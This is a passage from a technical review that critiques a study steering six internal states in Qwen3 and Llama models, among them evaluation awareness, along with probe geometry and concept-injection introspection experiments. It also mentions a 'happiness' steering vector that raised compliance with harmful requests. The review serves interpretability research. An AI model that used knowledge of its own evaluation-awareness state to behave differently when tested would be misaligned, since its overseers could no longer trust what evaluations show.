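| Qwen3-14B | −0.50 | +0.29 | +0.01 | −0.14 | −0.05 | +0.02 | 16 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | −0.18 | −0.14 | −0.12 | +0.44 | −0.04 | +0.13 | 16 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 0.00 | −0.44 | +0.49 | +1.13 | −0.50 | −0.31 | not given |
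| Llama-4-Scout | +0.33 | +0.07 | −0.07 | −0.63 | 0.00 | +0.79 | not given |

In the smallest model, five effects have the intended sign and the other is zero. In the four larger models, ten effects have the intended sign and twelve have the opposite sign.

Several of the numbers above contradict the paper's text. The researchers write that effort steering had a positive effect from 0.6B through 30B, but at 14B the effect was −0.14. They describe audience expertise as a state that the model encodes but doesn't use, because steering it changed the score by less than 0.05. At 235B, however, the change was −0.50, tied for the second-largest effect in the Qwen models. They also report that one to four states per model met their threshold for steerability, a change of at least 0.10, but by the numbers above, two to five did.

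The researchers suggest that the negative effects for evaluation awareness come from a "polarity mismatch", in which the internal direction for being evaluated runs opposite to the formality that their score measures. This explanation fits the 14B model, where the scored framing also made answers less formal, but not the 30B model, where the same framing raised the score by 0.64. The full results for the 30B model make the explanation even less plausible.

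| State steered at 30B | Score at −1 | Score at 0 | Score at +1 | Accuracy at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation awareness | 5.39 | 5.70 | 5.21 | 88% |
| Self-assessed capability | 4.77 | 4.64 | 4.63 | 88% |
| Perceived risk | 2.83 | 2.45 | 2.70 | 88% |
| Computational effort | −0.52 | −0.40 | −0.08 | 81% |
| Audience expertise | −0.12 | 0.12 | −0.15 | 88% |
| Intentionality | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.37 | 94% |

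Steering the model either toward or away from evaluation awareness lowered the score for that state. The same happened with audience expertise, while the score for perceived risk rose both ways. If a direction were simply reversed, steering toward the state would lower its score and steering away would raise it. Changes of the same sign look more like random variation, or an effect of disturbing the model at all. Even very weak steering can change one word early in an answer, and the rest of the answer can change as a result. A control using random directions would show how much the scores move for this reason, but the paper reports none.

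The last column gives the scores for runs in which nothing was added to the model. These range from 13 to 15 correct answers out of 16, so either the questions or the model's answers differed between runs.

This matters for the paper's most striking result on effort. At 30B, steering towards terse answers cut the average length by 28%, from 680 words to 491, and accuracy rose from 81% to 88%, a difference of one question. But the unsteered model averaged 686 words in the effort run and 503 in the runs for evaluation awareness and capability, which is close to the steered model's average. If the questions were the same, variation between runs alone can produce a gap of 183 words, almost as large as the reported effect. If the questions were different, the comparison within the effort run is still valid but depends on 16 answers.

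Most of the shortening also seems to have come from a few long answers. The brevity part of the score is

$$\text{brevity} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\text{words}}{300}\right),$$

so it ignores any cut that leaves an answer above 300 words. Average brevity rose only from 0.41 to 0.44, and the number of lines hardly changed. A fall of 189 words per answer is about 3,000 words in total, and the researchers allowed up to 4,096 tokens per answer. One or two rambling answers that came out short could account for nearly all of it.

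### From 25% to 44%

Li, Bai and colleagues give more weight to their finding that steering self-assessed capability in the 14B model raised accuracy from 25% to 44%. The steering also reduced hedging by 57% and increased the use of LaTeX by 45%. They take the accuracy gain as evidence that the direction affects the quality of reasoning as well as its style.

The 25% is the accuracy of the suppressed model. Without steering, accuracy was 38%. On 16 questions, these figures are four correct answers when suppressed, six at baseline and seven when enhanced, so making the model "more confident" added one correct answer. The whole range from suppressed to enhanced is three questions. The right test here is a paired one, which looks only at the questions whose result changed. In the most favourable case, exactly three questions changed and all went from wrong to right. A coin would land the same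 way three times in a row, in either direction, with probability

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^3 = 0.25.$$

The result would be weaker still if other questions changed in both directions and cancelled out. Similarly, the 57% fall in hedging was from seven hedges to three across all 16 answers.

The 14B model's baseline may also be low simply because its answers were cut off. They average 148 words, and only a quarter contain a boxed final answer. The researchers found that a 256-token limit had distorted an earlier run of the 30B model, which scored 81% to 94% once they raised the limit. They mention no such correction for the 14B model. If the same limit applied there, a vector that made the model give its final answer a few words sooner would raise accuracy without improving the reasoning.

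The effect also did not replicate at 30B. There, steering capability upwards increased hedging from 4.69 to 5.38 per answer and reduced accuracy from 88% to 81%, although self-correction did fall, from 4.31 to 3.13. The researchers suggest that the representation of capability is more deeply entangled with others in larger models. If true, this would be evidence against independent control.

### How strong was the push?

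The researchers used a steering vector of length 1 in every model and at every layer. They do not report the length of the activations, so the relative strength of the steering is unknown. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), which steers several models between styles of moral reasoning, gives a rough guide. Activations at layer 10 of an unquantized Qwen model had a length of about 50, and the effective steering strength was about 7, or 14% of the activation length. A vector of length 1 would be 2% of it. This percentage may be quite different in the models of the six-state study.

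Steering also moved the scores much less than the framings did, which suggests that the steering was weak. In the 30B model, the effort framings moved the effort score by 4.79, while steering moved it by 0.44, about a tenth as much. In the 14B model, the capability framings moved the capability score by 2.11, while steering moved it by 0.29.

The steering strength was probably also unequal between states. Activation vectors get longer with depth, so a unit vector is a larger relative push in an early layer than in a late one, and the best layer differed between states. In the 30B model, the effort probe was already perfect at the first layer, while the audience probe did best at layer 31. In the 14B model, most probes did best at layers 4 to 6, and the audience probe did best at layer 18.

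Steering the audience state had small effects, and the researchers conclude that the model encodes its audience without acting on it. The effects could equally be small because they steered this state at deeper layers, where activations are larger and a unit vector has less effect. Their claim that steering depends on the state rather than the size of the model has a similar problem, since Wu and colleagues note that activations also grow with model size. The researchers could separate these explanations by repeating the comparison with steering strengths matched relative to activation size.

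### One change can move several scores

The six scores would be a poor test of independence even with well-matched strengths and more questions, because most of them share components. The table shows how three simple changes in an answer would affect the scores. The audience score contains none of these components.

| Change in the answer | Evaluation | Capability | Risk | Effort | Intentionality |
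|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter | no change | falls | falls | rises | rises |
| More LaTeX | rises | rises | no change | falls | no change |
| More section headers | rises | rises | rises | no change | no change |

When the researchers added all six vectors to Llama-4-Scout, its average answer shrank from 103 words to 65. Answers of those lengths have brevity scores of 0.66 and 0.78. The effort score rose by 0.47 and intentionality by 0.15, while capability fell by 0.25 and risk by 0.30. These four scores depend on length, and each moved in the direction that a shorter answer would move it. The other two scores, which do not depend on length, changed by 0.06 or less. A single tendency to write less would be enough to produce this pattern.

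The results are similar for the smallest model, which has the most data. Over 200 questions, raising $\alpha$ from $-1$ to $+1$ lengthened answers from 275 to 292 words with the capability vector and shortened them from 290 to 283 with the effort vector. The unsteered length was 285 words in both cases. Each vector raised its own score, but this doesn't establish that the researchers steered two different states. One score increases with longer answers and the other with shorter ones, so two vectors that pushed the same variable in opposite directions could give the same result.

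The details published for the 14B model also show some off-target effects. The capability vector increased the use of LaTeX from 3.19 to 4.63 per answer, section headers from 1.38 to 1.88 per answer, and the share of answers with a boxed result from 25% to 31%. All three are components of the evaluation score, but the evaluation vector decreased them. By these measures, steering the model's view of its own ability made its answers more exam-like than steering its awareness of being tested did.

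A full cross-steering matrix for six states has 36 cells per model. The researchers report only the six on the diagonal, so 30 are missing for each model and 150 in total. Filling them in may not require new runs, because the scoring is automatic and the code is public. Anyone with the saved answers could apply all six scoring rules to each one. This would not solve the problem of shared ingredients.

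### Adding all six vectors at once

The main evidence for independent control is a joint experiment in which Li, Bai and colleagues added all six vectors at once, each at its own layer, while the models answered 16 SimpleQA questions. They reasoned that if the vectors all acted on a single feature, such as "someone has modified the prompt", adding them together would do no more than adding one, or would break the model's output. They expected each score to rise if the states were independent. The table shows the change from no steering to $\alpha = 1$.

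| Model | Evaluation | Capability | Risk | Effort | Audience | Intentionality | Scores that rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | −0.08 | +0.27 | −0.23 | −0.00 | −0.17 | −0.04 | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen3-14B | +0.08 | −0.01 | −0.07 | +0.02 | −0.07 | +0.01 | 3 of 6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | +0.25 | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.06 | −0.03 | +0.09 | 5 of 6 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | +0.21 | −0.14 | +0.07 | +0.06 | +0.85 | +0.00 | 4 of 6 |
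| Llama-4-Scout | −0.06 | −0.25 | −0.30 | +0.47 | +0.04 | +0.15 | 3 of 6 |

The researchers emphasise the 30B model, where five scores rose. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, at least five of six would rise with probability

$$\frac{6 + 1}{64} = \frac{7}{64} \approx 11\%.$$

With five models tested, the probability that at least one would do this well by chance is 44%. These figures are rough because scores that share components are not independent. But across all five models, 16 of 30 scores rose, and chance alone would give 15 on average. The number of rising scores went from one to three to five across the smaller Qwen models, which may be a trend with scale, though none of the six changes at 14B is larger than 0.08.

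Even if the rises at 30B are real, they need not involve five separate states. The researchers report that the steered answers were 5% shorter and contained more answer labels and boxed results. Such formatting raises the evaluation and risk scores and, where it includes headers or LaTeX, the capability score. Slightly shorter answers raise the effort and intentionality scores. These two changes in style could therefore account for all five rises.

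The combined result also conflicts with the single-state results. On its own, the evaluation vector lowered the evaluation score at 30B by 0.49 between no steering and $\alpha = 1$. With the other five vectors added, the score rose by 0.25. The difference could be due to chance, or to the change from maths problems to factual questions. Otherwise the other vectors must have raised the evaluation score, in which case the states are not independent. We can't tell which explanation is right, because the researchers did not run the vectors one at a time on SimpleQA. Their argument about a single shared feature needs the same comparison, because without it we don't know whether six vectors achieved more than one would have.

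The two examples in the paper make the joint effect look much larger than it was. Asked when the computer scientist Gordon Plotkin won a certain award, the unsteered 30B model wrote 739 words of guesses and doubts and settled tentatively on 2001. The steered model gave 2001 in 53 words without hedging. In the other example, about an artist at the Venice Biennale, the length fell from 757 words to 48. These two answers shrank by 1,395 words in total. All 16 answers together shrank by only 528 words, an average of 33 each, so the other 14 must have grown by about 62 words on average. The paper's summary that the steered answers were consistently and substantially shorter can't be right.

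### Adapters, metacognition and style

Li, Bai and colleagues judge that five of their six observations favour metacognition over the adapter hypothesis. These five include the transfer to SimpleQA, the joint steering results and the nearly perpendicular probe directions. The transfer result at 14B deserves most of the weight they give it, since an adapter that worked only on maths problems could not have produced it.

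A third hypothesis is that the vectors change a few general features of style, such as length and formality, which apply to any task. This would explain why the vectors work outside mathematics and why several scores move together. It would also explain why one answer can become terser, more formal and less hesitant at the same time, which the researchers consider hard to attribute to a single task-specific shortcut.

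The researchers acknowledge that many internal states can lead to the same behaviour, and they recommend human ratings or objective measures to strengthen the link between state and behaviour. They also accept that the true geometry may not be linear and that their six states may not be the natural divisions. In their limitations section, they do not mention the sample sizes or the missing data on off-target effects, which are larger problems for the claim of independent control.

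### What the study supports

The study's best evidence is that probes can read the framings. In the 14B and 30B models, probes identified the framing 80% to 100% of the time, with what appear to be 80 test prompts per state, and at 14B they still did so on a different kind of question. The framings also had distinct effects on behaviour, especially in the 235B model. Anyone comparing two models' benchmark results should therefore expect a sentence about scoring, stakes or expertise to affect those results.

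The evidence on steering is weaker. The effort vector in the 0.6B model has the best support, as it was tested on 200 questions and showed a steady trend across the three strengths. Step markers fell from 2.32 to 2.21 to 2.08 per answer, and the score rose each time. The effect on length was about 2.5%, and without a random-direction control we can't be sure that this particular direction caused it. It is still reasonable to think that a probe's direction can sometimes influence how a model writes, and that stronger steering could have much larger effects. These experiments don't show whether a model has six states that a researcher can set separately or a smaller number of stylistic tendencies that all six vectors affect.

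## Do directions at right angles mean separate states?

Near-right angles between probe directions don't show that a model has separate states. Random directions in a model's activation space are also nearly perpendicular, and two perpendicular probes can give almost the same scores. Li, Bai and colleagues found near-right angles between their six probes and used them to confirm "structural independence" and to justify adding all six vectors at once.

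The researchers measured angles by cosine similarity:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{w_1\cdot w_2}{\lVert w_1\rVert\,\lVert w_2\rVert}$$

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The researchers compared the weights of the most accurate probe for each of the six states, which gives 15 pairs. The largest cosine in any model was 0.25, an angle of about 76 degrees, between evaluation awareness and intentionality in the 14B model.

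### What chance predicts

Two random arrows on a sheet of paper have an average absolute cosine of 0.64. With more dimensions the average falls, because the cosine becomes a sum of many small products that mostly cancel. In $d$ dimensions it is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi d}}.$$

The table compares this value with the published cosines, ignoring their signs. Width is the number of entries in the residual stream.

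| Model | Width | Average expected by chance | Observed average | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1,024 | 0.025 | 0.037 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-14B | 5,120 | 0.011 | 0.061 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (3 pairs only) | 2,048 | 0.018 | 0.027 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 4,096 | 0.012 | 0.049 | 0.15 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 5,120 | 0.011 | 0.037 | 0.16 |

Every average is above the chance value, and the 14B model's average is more than five times that value. Cosines between random directions at that width would have a standard deviation of 0.014, so a cosine of 0.25 is about 18 standard deviations from zero. These directions overlap only slightly, but some pairs are clearly more alike than random directions would be.

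A probe that has learned nothing also looks independent by cosine similarity. Llama-4-Scout's audience probe was right only 43% of the time, worse than guessing, and its cosines with the other five probes all round to 0.00. In the smallest model, the intentionality probe scored exactly 50%, and none of its cosines exceeded 0.05.

Even a useful probe contains noise, which pushes the cosine between two probes' directions towards zero. Suppose two states have true directions with a cosine of 0.8, but each estimated direction has a cosine of only 0.3 with the true one. If the errors are unrelated, the estimated directions will have a cosine of about $0.8 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.07$. Noise on this scale is possible in the 14B model, where each probe had 5,120 weights and 320 training prompts. The researchers could measure the noise by training two probes for the same state on separate halves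 of the prompts and computing the cosine between them.

The compared probes also come from different layers. In the 14B model, the audience probe came from a much later layer than most of the others. Its cosines with the other five probes average 0.01, the value expected by chance. The ten pairs among those five average 0.087, about eight times the chance value. The audience state may be more distinct than the others, or cosines between distant layers may be a poor measure of whether two states are related.

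Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that comparing directions from different layers requires an explicit map from one layer to the other, even if the directions have the same number of entries. A direction can persist between layers, since each layer adds to the residual stream, but a model can also move the same information to a new direction. Comparing all six probes at one layer would be simpler. Layer 30 of the 30B model is one option, since every probe was at least 95% accurate there.

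### Weights and patterns

A probe's weights specify how to detect a state from an activation, but not how the activation changes when the state does. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, make this point about classifiers applied to brain recordings. If one electrode picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat, subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal, so the best weights are $(1, -1)$. The second electrode gets a weight of the same size as the first even though it picks up none of the signal.

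Haufe and colleagues call the weights a filter, and the change in the recordings that goes with the signal an activation pattern. In this example the pattern is $(1, 0)$. For a single probe with weights $w$, the pattern is proportional to

$$a \propto \Sigma w,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, a table of how much each pair of entries varies together.

Now take an activation with two entries that each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. One probe reads only the first entry and another reads only the second, so their weights are at right angles. Their patterns are

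$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.9\\ 0.9 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0.9\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.9\\ 0.9 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.9\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The cosine between the patterns is $1.8/1.81 = 0.994$, an angle of about 6 degrees. Across prompts, the two probes' scores correlate at 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together.

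Weights and patterns coincide only when the entries are uncorrelated, which Haufe and colleagues say is hardly ever true of real brain data. It doesn't seem to be true of language models either. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) studied emotion in models that handle text, audio and images. One or two directions dominated the raw activations, and matching an activation to the nearest of five emotion averages identified the emotion correctly only 24% to 40% of the time. After they removed the correlations from the activations, accuracy rose above 90%.

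The difference matters because Li, Bai and colleagues steered by adding the probe weights. In the two-entry example, this would raise the first entry without the second, which seldom happens in the model's ordinary activations. Adding the patterns instead would raise both entries, and the vectors for the two states would be almost identical.

### The dominant component

The six-state study also contains some evidence about patterns. When there are equal numbers of positive and negative prompts, the covariance between the activations and the labels is proportional to the difference between the mean activations for the two groups, so that difference approximates the activation pattern. Li, Bai and colleagues computed this difference for each state and ran a principal component analysis on the six results, which finds the direction that accounts for the most variation, then the direction at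 right angles to it that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on.

The first component explained 92% of the variance in the 0.6B model, 97% in the 14B, 72% in the 30B, 96% in the 235B and 68% in Llama-4-Scout. The researchers attribute it to a shared signal that "the prompt has been modified". They think the trained probes find separate directions for the six states within this shared structure.

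This explanation doesn't fit the design well. Both prompts in each pair had a framing sentence, so subtracting one activation from the other should remove any signal that only indicates a modified prompt. The signal would remain only if the positive framings produced more of it than the negative ones.

The analysis may also have removed a shared signal. Principal component analysis usually starts by subtracting the average of the vectors, which removes whatever all six share equally. The researchers don't say whether they did this. The sixth component explained 0.0% of the variance in all four models with full results. Subtracting the average would produce that result, but so would rounding a very small value to zero.

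Another possibility is that one of the six differences is much longer than the others. If five perpendicular vectors have length 1 and a sixth has length 10, the first component explains about

$$\frac{10^2}{10^2+5} = 95\%$$

of the variance, even though the six share nothing. One difference could be this long because its framing changes the model more, or because it comes from a deeper layer, where activations are longer. In Llama-4-Scout, two components explain 99.7% of the variance between them, which would fit two long vectors.

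If this is right, the dominant component is not evidence against separate states. To test this, the researchers could scale all six differences to length 1 and repeat the analysis without subtracting the average. The first component would still be large if the differences shared a signal, but it would explain only a sixth of the variance (17%) if they were all perpendicular. Publishing the cosines between the differences would also help.

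### Angles depend on the coordinates

A cosine also depends on the coordinates used for the activations. Suppose we multiply the second entry of every activation by 10 and adjust the later layers to keep the model's output the same. We must then multiply a steering vector's second entry by 10 to get the same effect, and divide a probe's second weight by 10 to get the same score. The next table shows what happens to two perpendicular arrows, $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$.

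| Type of arrow | New coordinates | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vectors | (1, 10) and (1, −10) | −0.98 |
| Probe weights | (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) | +0.98 |

The steering vectors become almost opposite and the probes almost identical, although the model's output and the probes' scores stay the same. Yao and colleagues therefore treat probe weights and steering vectors as different kinds of object, which a researcher can't use in place of each other without first choosing how to measure angles.

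How serious this problem is depends on where in the model the researcher reads the activations. Inside attention, a model compares vectors called queries and keys to decide which earlier tokens to use. Many changes of coordinates there leave the output unchanged, so Yao and colleagues conclude that angles between those vectors are not a property of the model. These changes don't affect the residual stream, so they don't invalidate the angles in the six-state study. But that study penalized large weights when fitting its probes, which makes the fitted direction depend on the scale of each entry in the activation vector.

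Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, propose a different measure of angle, the causal inner product:

$$\langle u, v\rangle_C = u^\top M v$$

They choose the matrix $M$ so that the result is zero for any two concepts that are causally separable, meaning that either can change while the other stays fixed. For example, a word's language and the gender of the person it refers to vary independently across "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". The measure amounts to a change of coordinates. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this change leaves the model's output probabilities the same because it transforms the context and word vectors in matching ways.

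We can apply a similar correction to the two-entry example by measuring the angle between the two patterns using the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix. The cosine is then 0.9, the same as the correlation between the probes' scores. The same pair of probes can therefore give a cosine of 0, 0.994 or 0.9, depending on what we compare and how we measure the angle.

The causal inner product would not settle whether the six states are separate. Its definition makes separable concepts perpendicular, so using it as a test would be circular unless $M$ came from another source. Park and colleagues avoid this by estimating $M$ from the covariance of the vectors for all the words in the vocabulary. But *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the right angles Park and colleagues observe appear practically everywhere, including places where they should not. Another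 problem is that the method applies to the vectors from which a model chooses its next word, while the six-state probes come from earlier layers. It is also hard to think of word pairs that differ only in the model's effort.

### From angles to effects

Even a correct angle at one layer doesn't determine what happens in later layers. If a later component responds to the sum of two entries, adding $(1, 0)$ or $(0, 1)$ raises its input by the same amount. Two perpendicular vectors can therefore have the same effect on an answer, such as shortening it.

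Later layers are also nonlinear. Models such as Qwen3 and Llama rescale each activation to a standard length before a layer uses it. For example, an activation of $(3, 4)$ has length 5 and becomes $(0.6, 0.8)$. If we add 3 to the first entry, the activation becomes $(6, 4)$, which rescales to about $(0.83, 0.55)$. The second entry falls from 0.8 to 0.55 even though we changed only the first. The effect is small for weak steering. Adding 0.1 to the first entry, which is 2% of the activation's original length, lowers the second only to about 0.79.

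The layer where a probe works best may also be a poor place to steer. Wang, Dang and colleagues tested this with emotions in three models. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which has 28 layers numbered from 0, a probe trained on audio or images recognised emotions in text best at layer 27, while steering worked best at layer 20. Across the three models, the best layer for steering was 48% to 74% of the way through the network, and the best layer for probing was 29% to 100% of the way through. In one model, the best layer for probing came before the best layer for steering.

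They report that steering towards joy was about 26 times as effective in the middle layers as at the best layer for reading it. The comparison is uneven because they steered at four middle layers but only one reading layer.

| Layers steered | Change in probability of joy | 95% interval | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 | +0.549 | 0.393 to 0.693 | −0.098 |
| 18 only | +0.152 | −0.004 to 0.313 | −0.067 |
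| 27 only | +0.021 | −0.078 to 0.128 | +0.019 |

When the vector is added at only one layer, the effect at layer 18 is about seven times the effect at layer 27, but both intervals include zero and each condition used only 30 prompts. Layer 27 is the last layer, so no later layer could respond to the added vector. The experiment still gives a good reason not to choose a steering layer by probe accuracy alone, as Li, Bai and colleagues did.

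If the same range held for Qwen3-14B, most of the vectors tested on it were added much too early, at 10% to 15% of its depth. The audience vector, at 46%, was the closest to the range, but steering with it hardly changed the audience score. Results on emotion in multimodal models may not carry over to metacognitive states in text models, and the 14B test was small.

### Vectors that mix concepts

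Perpendicular steering vectors can also share a concept. Suppose an evaluation vector makes answers more formal and longer, while an effort vector makes them more formal and shorter. If the directions for formality and length are perpendicular, we can write the vectors as $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. Their cosine is zero, but both raise formality by the same amount.

*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of mixing as common in steering vectors built from differences of means. It cites a "happiness" vector that made a model more willing to comply with harmful requests, and a feature for awareness of gender bias that increased age bias.

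To separate the concepts, they pair each activation from the positive texts with the most similar activation from the negative texts and subtract one from the other. They then train a small sparse autoencoder to rebuild each difference from a few component vectors. They steer the model with each component, have another language model describe how the answers change, and keep the components whose descriptions are relevant, accurate and distinct.

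Hiramatsu and colleagues tested the method on two datasets, two models and two layers per model, and report that the components had distinguishable effects. One test used a vector for unsafe answers, built from the most harmful and the harmless responses in a safety dataset. The vector contained components related to rejecting requests, and removing them changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way. This is better evidence of separation than an angle, because it comes from the model's behaviour. But the method keeps only components that a panel of language models judges to be distinct, so the finding that their effects differ is partly a result of the selection. The researchers do not claim that the components are linearly independent.

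Another study suggests that successful steering depends more on finding the right direction than on having perpendicular features. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, measured how well positive and negative examples separate with a signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma^+)+\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

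Here $\mu$ is the difference of means, and the denominator is the total variance within the two groups. Across six models and 38 datasets, this ratio correlated at 0.76 with how strongly the vector steered the model.

To find out why, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations from a known target direction and other features. The ratio closely followed how well the estimated vector matched the true direction (rank correlation 0.91), but had no detectable relation to the greatest overlap between features (−0.01). However, they measured only the behaviour that each vector was meant to change. Overlap between features might matter more for unwanted effects on other behaviours.

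Vectors for a single behaviour can also have low cosines with each other. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared seven ways of writing the training prompts for 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat. For any one behaviour, the resulting vectors pointed in different directions but steered about equally well. They also tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours.

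Anyone who uses angles to argue for separate states should therefore build several vectors for each state, using differently worded framings, and compare them at the same layer. If the angle between two evaluation vectors is as large as the angle between an evaluation vector and an effort vector, that angle is no reason to count evaluation and effort as two states.

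## Can a model tell which of its states was changed?

Language models can sometimes report that a researcher has altered their activations, but they are much worse at identifying the change. This limits the use of self-reports in a cross-steering matrix. If a model reports a change in confidence in response to any alteration, an effort vector will seem to affect confidence even if the two states are separate. Most of the evidence comes from injected words such as "bread" and emotions such as fear, so it bears only indirectly on states like confidence and effort.

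### Concept injection

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) introduced a test called concept injection, in which a researcher steers a model with the vector for a known concept and asks the model about its own state. Lindsey made the vector for "bread" by recording the activations just before the model answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average activations for 100 other words. He told the model that he would inject a "thought" on half the trials, then asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about.

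Lindsey counts a self-report as introspection only if it meets four criteria. The description must be true (accuracy), and it must depend on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description (grounding). The model must not infer the state from its own text, as it could after writing several sentences about the sea (internality). It must also represent the state as its own before describing it (metacognitive representation).

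The last criterion, metacognitive representation, is the hardest to test. A model injected with a vector for "love" might complete "I am thinking about" with "love". That report would be accurate and grounded, but the vector may only have made the word more likely. Lindsey therefore asks the model whether there is an injected thought, since there is no obvious reason for a "love" vector to produce a "yes". He regards this as indirect evidence of a metacognitive representation and does not claim to have demonstrated one.

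Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 passed the test on about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength, and Anthropic's other models generally did worse. The released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. Some variants that Anthropic had trained not to refuse requests gave many false alarms. Models that had only been through pretraining also gave many, and none of these pretrained models named injected concepts more often than it gave false alarms.

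A trial passed only if the model claimed to detect a thought before naming the right concept. The 20% therefore excludes trials in which a model noticed an injection but named the wrong concept. Lindsey's other results suggest that this happens. When he reversed the concept vectors and used them at twice the strength, Opus 4.1 reported a thought roughly as often as with the ordinary vectors, but the words it named followed no discernible pattern. Random vectors had to be about four times as long as the concept vectors to have any effect, and at that length the model reported a thought in 9 of 100 trials.

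The prompt also matters. Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without mentioning injections. Steering raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers hinted at the right concept. In other trials, the model mentioned the injected concept without reporting that it had detected one. After an injection of "ocean", for example, it denied detecting a thought and added that the ocean remained calm.

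### Did the model mean to say it?

Lindsey also tested whether a model can tell what it meant to say. He gave the model a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and asked which word came to mind. He filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", in place of the model's own answer, then asked whether the model had meant to say it or had said it by accident. Opus 4.1 typically called it an accident.

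He then repeated the conversation, but added the "bread" vector while the model read the sentence, before the filled-in answer. Opus 4.1 more often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes made up a reason for having thought of it. In one case it gave a reason, then called it bizarre and retracted it.

Lindsey ran this test on 50 random pairs of sentences and words. As a control, he injected a random other concept to check that the effect depended on the vector matching the word. In a second control, he injected the right concept during the later question instead of the sentence, and this had no similar effect. He also checked whether the model could still copy the sentence, in case the vector had overwritten it.

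This is the closest thing to a causal test of reported intention. The conversation's text is the same with and without the vector, so the model can't get its answer from the text alone. The effect also depends on using the vector for the matching concept, whereas a general tendency to say "yes, I meant it" would appear with any concept. The timing also fits, because an intention has to come before the act.

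But the vector may have made the sentence seem to be about bread, so that "bread" looked like a reasonable answer, instead of changing an intention. One of Lindsey's sentences is "Fresh bread was baking in the oven", and a model could accept "bread" as a response to that sentence without any record of having planned it. The model's ability to copy the sentence doesn't rule this out, because it could keep the words and still gain the association. One way to check would be to compare the vector with a sentence that makes the word equally relevant in plain text.

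Lindsey suggests that some attention heads (the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens) compare the word in the answer with the word that earlier activations had predicted. This simple mechanism would use a real internal record of what the model was about to say, which is close to an intention in the functional sense, but it would not require the model to represent that it meant the word.

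The results for other models are harder to interpret. For each model, Lindsey reports the largest reduction in disavowals across all layers and strengths. The largest of many noisy differences will often be above zero, so the small effects in the weaker models may be due to chance.

The experiment also gives some evidence that models report thoughts and intentions through different mechanisms. In Opus 4.1, injection affected reported intention most at a layer slightly past the middle of the network and had no effect two-thirds of the way through. Lindsey also used the same sentences and injected at the same tokens, but asked the model to name the word it was thinking about. In that test, injection worked best at the later layer. The two reports therefore respond to different interventions, although the questions also differ.

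### Noticing a change without naming it

Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that a model detects that something unusual has happened, but not what it was. They repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models. The table gives the range across layers, counting only coherent responses.

| Model | Claimed to detect a thought | Named the concept |
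|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 3.6% to 53.9% | 1.3% to 13.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% to 31.7% | 0.7% to 12.9% |

Neither model gave a false alarm, but the researchers ran only 30 unsteered trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. Zero false alarms in 30 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%.

The most common wrong answer for the injected concept was "apple", which made up 75% of Qwen's wrong answers and 21% of Llama's. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong answers tended to be more concrete and more positive than the injected concepts. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models fall back on default answers, since a mechanism sensitive to content should produce wrong answers related to the injected concept.

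Their grading weakens this argument. They told the grading model to accept any answer close in meaning to the correct one, and to mark an answer wrong only if it was clearly unrelated. "Cold" for "snow" would count as correct, so the answers marked wrong were bound to be unrelated. The low rates of correct naming are better evidence, because the models did badly even under this lenient rule.

Three further experiments separate detecting an injected concept from naming it. In the first, the researchers replaced the model's opening "Ok." with the injected word, for example "Bread." This raised correct naming more than detection at every layer, by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen, compared with 11.4 for detection. In the second, they stopped steering before the model began its reply. Detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the concept far less often when the injection was at layers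 50 to 90. In the third, they recorded when each guess appeared. With injection at layer 35, wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the reply and correct ones after about 43, as though continued steering had gradually pushed the model towards the right word.

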